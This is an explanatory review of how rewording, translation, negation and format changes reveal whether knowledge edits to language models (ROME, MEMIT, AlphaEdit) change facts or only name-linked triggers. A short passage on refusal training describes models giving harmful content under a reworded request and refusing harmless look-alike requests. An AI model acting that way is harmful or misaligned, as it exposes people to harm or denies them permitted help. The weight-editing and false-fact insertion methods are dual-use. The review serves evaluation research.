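# Rewording, translation and question format as tests of whether a change to a language model reached a concept

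## What the test is and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After the main training run, developers often change the model. *Model editing* corrects a single fact through a small, targeted change to the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. *Unlearning* changes the model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some specified knowledge. *Synthetic document finetuning* implants a belief by training the model on many generated texts that take the belief for granted. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests. All of these are *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to a model's behaviour made by editing its weights, training it further, or altering its internal activity while it runs.

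After an intervention on a language model, the developer usually finds the new behaviour on prompts like those used to make the change, but this doesn't show what changed inside the model. A common way to find out is to keep a prompt's content the same and change its *surface form*, which is its wording, language or question format. For example, the developer might reword the prompt, translate it, or turn an open question into a multiple-choice one. If the new behaviour persists, that suggests the intervention reached the concept and not merely the words. This conclusion is often right, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which need separate evidence.

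### Why success on the training prompts settles little

As text passes through the network, each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *representation* is a pattern of activations that encodes particular content. Some properties correspond to a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations along which the activations shift when the property is present. Researchers detect these properties with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train on the activations to distinguish, for example, true statements from false ones.

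Ordinary further training does not act on representations directly. The developer supplies prompts *x* with desired answers *y*, and training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x),

summed over all the training pairs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that this objective scores every pair separately: nothing in it ties the answer on one prompt to the answer on a related prompt. Suppose every training prompt contains the same phrase. One set of weights might encode a changed fact, and another might merely link the phrase to the new answer. Both get the same score. Which of them training arrives at depends on matters outside the formula, such as how varied the prompts are and where the weights started.

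A *concept-level change* is a change to an internal representation that the model uses whenever a given content comes up, however it is expressed. A *surface pattern* is a regularity in words, tokens or layout that a model can respond to without using the meaning. After a concept-level change, the new behaviour should appear in surface forms that the training never included, and it should stop when the meaning changes, even if nearly all the words stay the same. A response to a surface pattern disappears when the same meaning is put in different words, and persists when the words stay but the meaning changes.

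### The two conditions

Write *f(x)* for the content of a model's answer to prompt *x*: the city it names, for instance, so that "Lisbon" and the French "Lisbonne" count as one answer. Let *g* be a change of surface form. *Invariance* is the condition that

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every meaning-preserving change g.

The other condition concerns *contrast items*, prompts that look like the original but mean something different, so that the right behaviour differs:

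f(c) ≠ f(x) for every contrast item c.

Strictly, *f(c)* should be the appropriate answer to *c*, not just a different answer. Pres and colleagues call the general form of this requirement equivariance, meaning that a given change in the input should produce the corresponding change in the output, or *f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))*.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly invariant. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, found this when they built ParaRel, which much of the later work on paraphrased facts builds on. It holds 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", each with a blank for the answer. They defined consistency as the share of pattern pairs on which a model fills the blank identically.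 Their best model, a version of Google's BERT, reached 61.1 percent. A baseline that always named the most common answer for the relation reached 100 percent, but was right only 23.1 percent of the time. They also trained a smaller BERT to give the same answer across paraphrases. When they left out the language-modelling objective that was normally part of this training, consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent and accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent.

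*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paired the two conditions slightly earlier. It took the idea from software engineering, where a "metamorphic" test checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when nobody knows the correct output in advance. Its CheckList method has invariance tests, in which the prediction must stay the same, and directional tests, in which it must change in a stated way. The paper tested two models that decide whether two questions are duplicates, each about 91 percent accurate on the standard benchmark. Swapping in a synonym changed the verdict on about 13 percent of pairs. Changing a name in only one of the two questions should mean they are no longer duplicates, but the models still called 30 to 35 percent of those pairs duplicates. On pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", one model failed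 98 percent of the time. On these tests, the contrast items exposed considerably more errors than the synonyms did. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) adds a strict scoring rule, under which a model gets credit for a set of neighbouring items only if it gets every one right.

In refusal training, failing either condition is a familiar error. A model fails invariance if it declines a harmful request in one wording but gives usable harmful content in another (*unsafe compliance*). Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (*over-refusal*) is a failure on a contrast item.

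### One edit, three possible results

Suppose a developer tries to edit a model so that it treats Porto, instead of Lisbon, as the capital of Portugal. The edit uses one sentence, "The capital of Portugal is", and afterwards the model completes it with "Porto". At least three things could have happened. The model may have memorised a new ending for that one sentence. It may have learned to answer "Porto" to any question that contains the word "Portugal" and asks for a city. Or the fact itself may have changed in the model.

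| Test | Prompt | Memorised sentence | Trigger on the name | Changed fact (the right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | The capital of Portugal is … | Porto | Porto | Porto |
| Rewording | Which city serves as Portugal's capital? | Lisbon | Porto | Porto |
| Translation | Quelle est la capitale du Portugal ? | Lisbon | Porto | Porto |
| Multiple choice | Portugal's capital is (a) Lisbon, (b) Porto, (c) Braga | a | b | b |
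| Negation | Which is not the capital of Portugal, Lisbon or Porto? | Porto | Porto | Lisbon |
| Another fact that should follow | In which city does Portugal's parliament sit? | Lisbon | Porto | Porto |
| Another fact that should stay | What is Portugal's largest city? | Lisbon | Porto | Lisbon |

Rewording is enough to expose the memorised sentence. It does nothing to expose the name trigger, which passes the rewording, the translation and the multiple-choice question. The trigger even passes the question about parliament, which a tester might have taken for good evidence that the consequences of the edit had spread. Pres and colleagues distinguish a memorised "pointwise edit" from a fact whose logical implications the model also adopts, and questions about implications are the usual way to tell them apart. Here they fail to, because the implied answer happens to be the word that the trigger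 produces. Only the negation and the question about the largest city give the trigger away. (Negation turns out to be a hard item for real edited models too.)

The trigger passes the translation row partly because French spells the country's name as English does. A Japanese version might well fail to set it off. A rewording that avoids the name, such as "the capital of the country directly west of Spain", would distinguish the trigger from the changed fact without a contrast item. How much a pass shows therefore depends on which words the variations keep. The negation row can't distinguish the memorised sentence from the trigger, because the answer is "Porto" whether the old belief is intact or the trigger fired. A single row rarely identifies what happened, so the tester has to read the whole column.

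### From a pass to a conclusion

Written out in full, the inference from a good result to a concept-level change runs as follows.

1. The varied prompts mean the same as the original prompt, and the contrast items do not.
2. The scoring picks up the answer the model actually gave, and the model would give it again.
3. Before the intervention, the model could already answer comparable questions in these surface forms.
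4. After the intervention, the new behaviour holds across the surface forms and stops at the contrast items.
5. No surface pattern, and no set of separate changes, would have produced the same results.

Therefore the intervention changed a representation that the model uses in all of these forms.

The experiment supplies only the fourth line. When a model passes, most of the doubt is about the fifth, which could be false in three main ways.

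The name trigger is a simple case. A trigger that needed both "Portugal" and some word to do with government would leave the answer about the largest city correct, so that contrast item would not detect it. Each contrast item rules out only the triggers that it would set off, and no finite list rules out all of them. A trigger that fired exactly when a question depended on the capital of Portugal would be hard to distinguish from a changed fact by questioning the model.

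A model might store separate copies of a fact, for example one per language, and the intervention might have changed each copy. The model's behaviour would then look the same across wordings, languages and formats even though no shared representation produced it. Editing a fact in one language and testing it in another gives evidence about whether models share storage across languages.

If the developer trained the model on rewordings and translations, passing a test on those same prompts shows only that the model succeeds on its training prompts. *Consistency training* uses such variations by design, since it trains a model to behave or compute the same way on two versions of a prompt. After such training, a pass is informative only on material that the training left out. Elazar and colleagues, for example, trained on three relations and tested on 25 others, where their full method raised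 consistency by 5.8 points.

A failure has its own rival explanations, and these attack the first three lines.

A model may have learned the new fact and still answer badly in a language or format it handles poorly. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on an English corpus and another on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each in its own language on a grade-school science benchmark. With the usual multiple-choice scoring, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability, the English model scored 71.6 percent and the Spanish model 66.3. When the models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent. These answers had to match a reference exactly, a strict standard, as the low scores suggest, and one that could hide small differences. Still, a five-point gap that disappears when the format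 changes is weak evidence that the models differ in knowledge.

Testers usually have another language model write the paraphrases, and some of these change the question's meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used automatic checks and retries, but reading through the results still turned up rewordings that had added or dropped information. Even if only 3 percent of rewordings change the meaning, about 14 percent of questions with five rewordings will have at least one that does.

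Models normally sample their answers, so the same prompt can give different results on different runs. Asking the identical question several times shows how much of an apparent effect of wording is random variation.

A model can represent the new capital correctly and still fail the test because it makes an error at a later step, such as matching "Porto" to the letter b. The tester's scoring software can also be at fault. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On one benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Nearly all of Gemma-2's apparent sensitivity to wording on that benchmark therefore came from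 the scoring.

### What an untouched model does under rewording

Most of these faults would also affect answers about unedited facts, so the test needs a baseline, which is how often an ordinary, long-established fact holds in the same rewordings. Suppose an edited fact holds in 80 of 100 rewordings. If the ordinary fact holds in 82, the edit has worked about as well as could be expected, but if it holds in all 100, something is wrong with the edit.

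Several recent studies measure how much ordinary benchmark answers shift, and they show that average accuracy is a bad guide to it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks, in the original wording and in paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. Human readers confirmed that 92 to 98 percent of a sample of the paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the originals. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but individual answers changed much more. On a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent in the original wording and 38.4 percent by majority vote over all the wordings. These scores were close because gains and losses cancelled out. The majority verdict differed from the original one on 13.9 percent of the questions, and verdicts conflicted across wordings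 on 29.7 percent. Across all models and benchmarks, these two figures went as high as 23 and 48 percent.

The factual benchmarks can overstate how often a model knows an answer only some of the time. Their verdicts can be right, wrong or "not attempted", so a model that alternates between a wrong answer and no answer counts as conflicted. One small model in the study had conflicting verdicts on 47 percent of the short factual questions but answered only about 1 percent correctly, so very little of that conflict can come from intermittent knowledge. School mathematics problems are easier to interpret because a verdict is only right or wrong. On these, 15 percent of sets conflicted for GPT-4.1 and 48 percent for the smallest model.

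Faghih and colleagues also separate the questions that a model gets right in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. They treat the second group as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, though more attempts also produce more lucky guesses. Janeiro and colleagues score each multiple-choice option by its most favourable wording because they want to know whether the model has the fact in any form. For interventions, the right rule depends on the aim. An edited fact should hold in every wording, but a test of unlearning should check whether any wording still draws out the removed knowledge, since one is enough to show that something remains.

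Multiple-choice answers are unstable under rewording too. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks five times and tested 34 models. On average, 15 to 30 percent of questions drew more than one answer across the six versions, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The problem of the constant answer appeared again. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters (weights), the more consistent models tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Several of the weakest models had almost identical scores of about 24 percent, close to chance with four options, as one would expect if a model picked the same option number every time.

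The size of the shift depends heavily on what the tester changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the drop in score from the clean prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.38 points, while word-level damage such as typos and odd spacing lowered it by 6.49. For OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.66 and 9.32. An 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family lost 0.60 points to paraphrasing and 16.47 to stray quotation marks, spaces and line breaks around the prompt. A baseline for rewording therefore cannot serve as a baseline for layout changes. The low paraphrase figures may also understate the effect of rewording, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions plainer.

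Romanou and colleagues put a number on the overall share of wording as well. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they split its variance in two:

Var(Y) = Var over questions of the average score + average over questions of the variance across versions.

The first term on the right side reflects how hard the questions are, and the second reflects how often answers to the same question switch between right and wrong. Switching made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each prompt ran only once, so the second term also includes chance variation.

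Scoring probably accounts for some of this, and Hua's result suggests it may account for most. But Hua's 12 templates changed only the instructions around a question, which is a milder test than rewording the question itself. Even when Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers, correctness depended on the template for 27 percent of the questions. All these figures come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were steadier, so a test on a current model needs a baseline from that model.

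The unevenness may also extend to a model's internal representations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ask whether unedited models apply sound knowledge badly or whether the knowledge itself is brittle. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in the activations of ten models, then did the same with statements that contained typos, had inverted word order, or were translated into French and Spanish. The separation was close to perfect on unaltered English statements. It weakened as the text became less like ordinary training text, and translation weakened it more than the text's unfamiliarity would predict. Negation did not measurably weaken it. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer did not indicate a more robust representation.

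Typos and machine translation can destroy information in a statement as well as change its wording, so the finding is somewhat less stark than the title suggests. Haller and colleagues also fitted a fresh probe to each altered set of statements, which tested whether truth was readable in each surface form but left open whether the same direction encoded it in all of them. Even so, if an unmodified model does not represent its oldest facts equally well in every surface form, a new fact that does as well as the old ones is represented as deeply as can be expected in that model.

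## Edited facts under rewording and negation

Researchers have edited facts in language models since at least 2020, and they have usually checked the edits on reworded prompts. The reported scores were high, often above 95 percent, but two later papers dispute what they mean. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the success to lenient scoring. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often still give the edited answer when "not" is added to the prompt, and concluded that edits probably exploit shortcuts instead of meaning.

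### How the methods write a fact

The best-known family of methods, "locate-then-edit", finds where a model retrieves a fact and changes the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) started it with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle).

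To find where the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts, they ran it three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its value from the normal run. An activation mattered if restoring it brought the right answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. Attention, which moves information between positions, mattered more at the end of the prompt.

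Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve stored properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the relevant property to the position where the model produces the answer.

A feed-forward block ends by multiplying a vector *k* by a weight matrix *W*. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table, with *k* as the key and the output *v = Wk* as the value. It edits a fact in three steps.

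1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in the subject's name, record *k* at the name's last token, and average. Call the result *k\**.
2. **Find the value.** Search by gradient descent for an output vector *v\** that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A second term in the objective holds the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
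3. **Change the weights** so that *k\** now produces *v\**:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here *C* is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by *k\** gives exactly *v\**. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by

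(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The shift always has the same direction, and the fraction on the right sets its size. The fraction is 1 for the subject's own key and near 0 for keys that have little in common with it.

The key is computed from texts that contain random words and the subject's name, so the relation enters only through the value in step 2. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the word "not" therefore has no effect on the activation at "Darrieux". Where ROME changes the weights, the edit is triggered by the subject's name. Whether the whole model treats the edit as a fact depends on what the later layers do with the value.

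Later methods keep this design. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. Its update for one layer is

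Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of *K₁* are the new keys, *R* is the gap between the desired values and the current outputs, and *C₀* represents the keys to leave alone. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the original questions and 89.7 percent of paraphrases.

Edits made in succession tend to damage one another and the rest of the model. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by multiplying the update Δ by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0, where *K₀* holds keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Since (W + ΔP)K₀ then equals WK₀, the layer's outputs for those keys stay the same (approximately, because the method treats small eigenvalues as zero). After 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent on the edited prompts and 94.2 percent on rewordings,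 compared with 65.7 and 64.7 percent for MEMIT. The projection protects other facts, but the key still represents only the subject.

The subject's last token also appears to be the best place to edit in models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same peak in these models, with a sharp drop after the subject. Unlike in models that process text from left to right, a "not" after the subject can at least influence the key.

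### The standard scores

For their tests Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert, for example that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. Each record has two reworded prompts and ten prompts about similar subjects. Write *o\** for the new object and *oᶜ* for the old one. The three main scores are all comparisons of probabilities:

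- The *efficacy score* is the share of edits after which P(o\*) > P(oᶜ) on the edited prompt.
- The *paraphrase score*, which many papers call generalization, is the share of reworded prompts on which P(o\*) > P(oᶜ).
- The *neighbourhood score*, or specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects, for which the old object is right, on which P(oᶜ) > P(o\*).

On GPT-2 XL, ROME had a paraphrase score of 96.4 percent and a neighbourhood score of 75.4, close to the unedited model's 78.1. On GPT-J its paraphrase score was 99.1. The neighbourhood score revealed a problem with ordinary fine-tuning that the paraphrase score missed. Fine-tuning GPT-J gave a paraphrase score of 96.6 but a neighbourhood score of 10.3, because the model now gave the new object a higher probability than the original for almost every subject.

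These scores have two weaknesses. An edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even when it would answer with something else. The scores also don't measure the size of that difference. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's average gap between the two probabilities fell from 97.9 points on the edited prompts to 62.7 on the rewordings, a large drop that the 96.4 percent score doesn't reflect.

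The neighbourhood prompts also change the subject. A trigger on Darrieux's name never fires on a prompt about someone else, so it can do well on all three scores. None of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the subject and change the relation, as the question about Portugal's largest city did.

Meng and colleagues had some evidence that a ROME edit does more than make one word more likely. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with the first vaccine. But a loose association between Curie and medicine might be enough to produce such text, and these are a few chosen samples.

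### Separating rewording from scoring

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three public question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They edited models only on questions the models had previously got wrong, inserting each correct answer into a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for the same edits under the older scoring.

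The methods in this average scored very differently. FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning, scored 61.1 percent, ROME 58.5 and MEMIT 55.2. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate codebook instead of changing the model's weights, scored 1.2 percent.

The two kinds of scoring differ in four ways. Older tests gave the model only the question, while the realistic test puts an instruction such as "Please answer the question" before it. Older tests used *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, whereas in normal use a model has to build on its own output. Older tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, while the realistic test lets the model write until it stops. Finally, older tests gave partial credit for matching tokens, while in the realistic test another language model marks the whole answer right or wrong.

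Yang and colleagues varied these choices separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row adds one change to the row above:

| Scoring (percent correct) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four older choices | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
| Model builds on its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
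| Whole answer marked right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
| Model runs until it stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

When the changes are made in this order, the last one causes the largest loss for the three methods that still work, though a different order would divide the losses somewhat differently. Yang and colleagues consider teacher forcing the most serious problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the right answer, so they attribute part of the loss in the last row to it as well.

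Not all of the losses bear on whether the edit reached the concept. Teacher forcing hides real failures, since a model that has already received "Wilhelm Conrad" needs little knowledge to add "Röntgen". But failing to stop after a correct answer is little evidence of whether a model has the fact. One edited model correctly named Röntgen as the first physics laureate and then repeated his name over and over, which makes it useless in practice. The instruction in the second row is itself a small change of surface form, and it lowered ROME's score by 5.5 points and GRACE's by almost 59.

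The full experiment covered three models and three datasets, with original and reworded prompts under both kinds of scoring. These are the averages, in percent:

| Dataset | Older scoring, original wording | Older scoring, reworded | Realistic scoring, original wording | Realistic scoring, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 79.2 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 40.5 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
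| QAEdit | 95.6 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 35.1 |

On CounterFact, rewording lowers the success rate by 56 points under the older scoring and 27 under the realistic scoring, roughly half of the successes in each case. On QAEdit, realistic scoring alone lowers it by 57 points, and rewording lowers it by only about 4 more. Most of the headline fall from about 96 to 38.5 percent therefore comes from the change in scoring, so it is poor evidence that edits fail under rewording. The CounterFact figures are much better evidence for that.

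The 4-point loss on QAEdit understates the loss for the methods that work, because it includes GRACE, whose scores rise under rewording from 1 or 2 percent to between 8 and 10. ROME falls from 61 to 47 percent and MEMIT from 59 to 50, averaged over the three models. Editing probably did not cause GRACE's rise. GRACE leaves the original weights in place, so the unedited model could perhaps already answer these questions in the new wording. That would fit the finding of Faghih and colleagues that verdicts on the same question often change with the phrasing.

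In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect directly. They selected facts that each model got wrong in one wording before editing, yet the unedited models answered some of the rephrased, multiple-choice, reversed and yes-or-no versions correctly. An edit should therefore get credit only for the improvement over the unedited model's score. Of the seven methods they tested, only one improved these scores more than slightly, and it puts the new fact into the prompt without changing any weights.

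CounterFact may be harder than QAEdit because its edits replace a fact the model already has with a false one, so the old answer still competes with the new one. QAEdit's edits correct wrong answers. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. In the original evaluation, ROME scored 96 to 99 percent on CounterFact rewordings, but the new object only had to be likelier than the old one. On the three later models, it scored 42 to 47 percent under token matching and 42 to 49 percent under realistic scoring. The choice of models accounts for an unknown part of that gap, but the leniency of the original comparison must account for some of it.

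Other work also suggests that the usual tests make single edits look more successful than they are. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested edited models with variations in meaning and wording and found that editing consistently made their answers more uncertain. Existing benchmarks do not measure this uncertainty.

### The edited answer after "not"

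Liu and colleagues reversed the meaning of the prompt while keeping nearly all its words. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four datasets. Some edits used an ordinary sentence ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and others its negation ("is not English"). They then queried the edited models with both forms. A negated query has no single right completion, so they counted how often the model produced the edit target ("English" in this example), which it should avoid when either the edit or the query is negated but not both.

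For MEMIT on Llama-3, the model produced the target in these percentages of cases:

| Dataset | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, a model edited to treat English as Darrieux's mother tongue would typically still say "English" when asked what her mother tongue is not. Editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English makes the model say that it *is* English about four times out of five (last column), which is at least as bad a result for the editing methods.

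Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Both methods search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and neither requires the change to reflect meaning. Liu and colleagues infer that the edit ties the subject's last token directly to the target, and that the words in between contribute little.

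ROME's three steps make this plausible. The search for the value rewards any vector that makes "English" likely after the training prompt. If the prompt ends in "is not", a vector that makes "English" likely after any text about Darrieux fully satisfies this objective. The objective contains no examples of prompts where the target would be wrong, except any that happen to be covered by the term that preserves the subject's general nature.

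Wiki-Counterfact does not fit the general claim. MEMIT produced the target after "is not" in 6.2 percent of cases there, and all nine methods fell between 4 and 8 percent on Llama-3 and between 2 and 15 percent on Qwen2.5. Adding "not" to these prompts stopped the target from appearing in the great majority of cases where it had appeared before. The paper states that all the methods collapse on all four datasets and describes the rates on Wiki-Counterfact as usually higher than elsewhere, but its table shows far lower rates for negated queries on that dataset.

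A result in the appendix partly explains this. Liu and colleagues also scored the same negated queries by the older method, which checks only whether the target is more likely than the original answer. By that measure, MEMIT's rate on Wiki-Counterfact was 80.3 percent. The edited model therefore still favoured the new object over the old one after "not", but some other word was usually more likely than either. It seems that the association between name and target was present on this dataset too, and that the rest of the sentence determined whether it reached the output. It is unclear why the rest of the sentence had this effect here and not on CounterFact. The results support a narrower claim than the original, that the words between subject and answer often fail to block an edited answer, and that how often they fail depends heavily on the dataset.

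A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the negated queries. Suppose the original Llama-3 completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" about 70 percent of the time. The edited fact would then behave like the fact it replaced, and the experiment would have found a weakness of language models in general, not of editing in particular. If the rate were 10 percent, the result would be a serious criticism of editing.

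Unedited models may have trouble with negation. If ROME's tracing experiments locate facts correctly, a model also retrieves an ordinary fact at the subject's last token, before it has read "not", and only later processing can cancel it. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often wrongly classify negated text as hallucinated. Using AlphaEdit to write negated facts into the models, 1,000 of them in one version, improved this only slightly. Yet Haller and colleagues found that a probe could separate true from false statements about as well with negation as without. A model may therefore represent a negated statement adequately and still continue it badly, so its output after "not" is a poor guide to what it represents.

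The negation failure may also come partly from the number of edits. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, before testing. They modified every method to protect earlier edits, which kept scores on the edited prompts high but may not have protected the model's handling of ordinary grammar. In Yang's experiments, where the methods lacked this protection, 1,000 edits made one at a time reduced the scores of ROME and MEMIT to almost zero. Repeating the test with one edit per fresh model would show how much of the negation failure comes from accumulated damage.

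### Judging a statement instead of completing it

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. This tests the same fact, but the answer no longer contains the target word, so a mechanism that merely produces "English" does not help the model pass. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 completed 93.4 percent of the CounterFact prompts with the new object but labeled only 37.3 percent of the corresponding statements true. The drop was smaller for Llama-3, from 98.2 to 64.6 percent. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3 labeled 76.5 percent of the statements true.

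The test used only statements of the edited fact, for which the expected answer is always "true". It included no statements of the old fact, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, which a successfully edited model should reject. "Accuracy" here is the share of "true" answers, so a model that said "true" to everything would score very well. Qwen2.5 edited with a method called EMMET seems to have had this bias toward "true" on the MQuAKE dataset. It produced the new object in only 38.2 percent of completions but answered "true" to 74.1 percent of the statements, compared with 12 to 17 percent for the other eight methods. Without false statements, the test cannot show whether EMMET instilled the facts unusually well or made the model more likely to answer "true" to any statement.

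The rules for dropping items have the opposite effect, making the scores lower than a symmetrical rule would. Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model called true both before and after the edit, because those show no change, but they kept statements that it called true before and false after, and counted them as failures. The prompt also told the models to be a "strict fact-checker", and if that made them tend to answer "false", it would lower the scores too. The paper does not report how often the unedited models answered "true" for facts they had learned.

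The drop on Qwen2.5 is large enough to suggest that many edits do not carry over to this format, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The Llama-3 figures offer the methods some support. The unedited model had rejected most of the statements that counted, and AlphaEdit led the model to accept about three quarters of them. A link from a name to an output word would not obviously produce that result, but a general bias towards "true" could, and so could the model now treating "English" as a good fit next to "Darrieux".

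A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had included the missing control by asking some yes-or-no questions whose right answer was "yes" and others whose right answer was "no". A model that favoured one answer regardless of the question could not pass both. Six of the seven methods improved results little or made them worse, as with the other question types.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used a different format, with the old and new answers as options. They tested AlphaEdit and two newer methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit produced the exact new answer in 78.0 percent of cases without teacher forcing (96.2 percent with it), and in 67.8 percent after rewording. Asked to choose between the two answers, the edited models picked the new one considerably less often than their generation scores would suggest. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance".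 A bias towards "yes" or "true" cannot help a model choose between two answers. Showing the old answer may make the model more likely to pick it, but if the edit had replaced the fact, this should have little effect.

### A trigger on the name

The most direct evidence about what edits change comes from the weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tried to undo ROME and MEMIT edits without knowing which facts they concerned. The researchers trained a single binary mask, a pattern of weights to switch off, on a set of edited models. It reversed 80 percent of those edits and more than 70 percent of edits outside the training set. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98 to 38 percent, so the edits depend on what it removes. The mask works by eliminating excessive attention in the later layers. The paper concludes that edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it.

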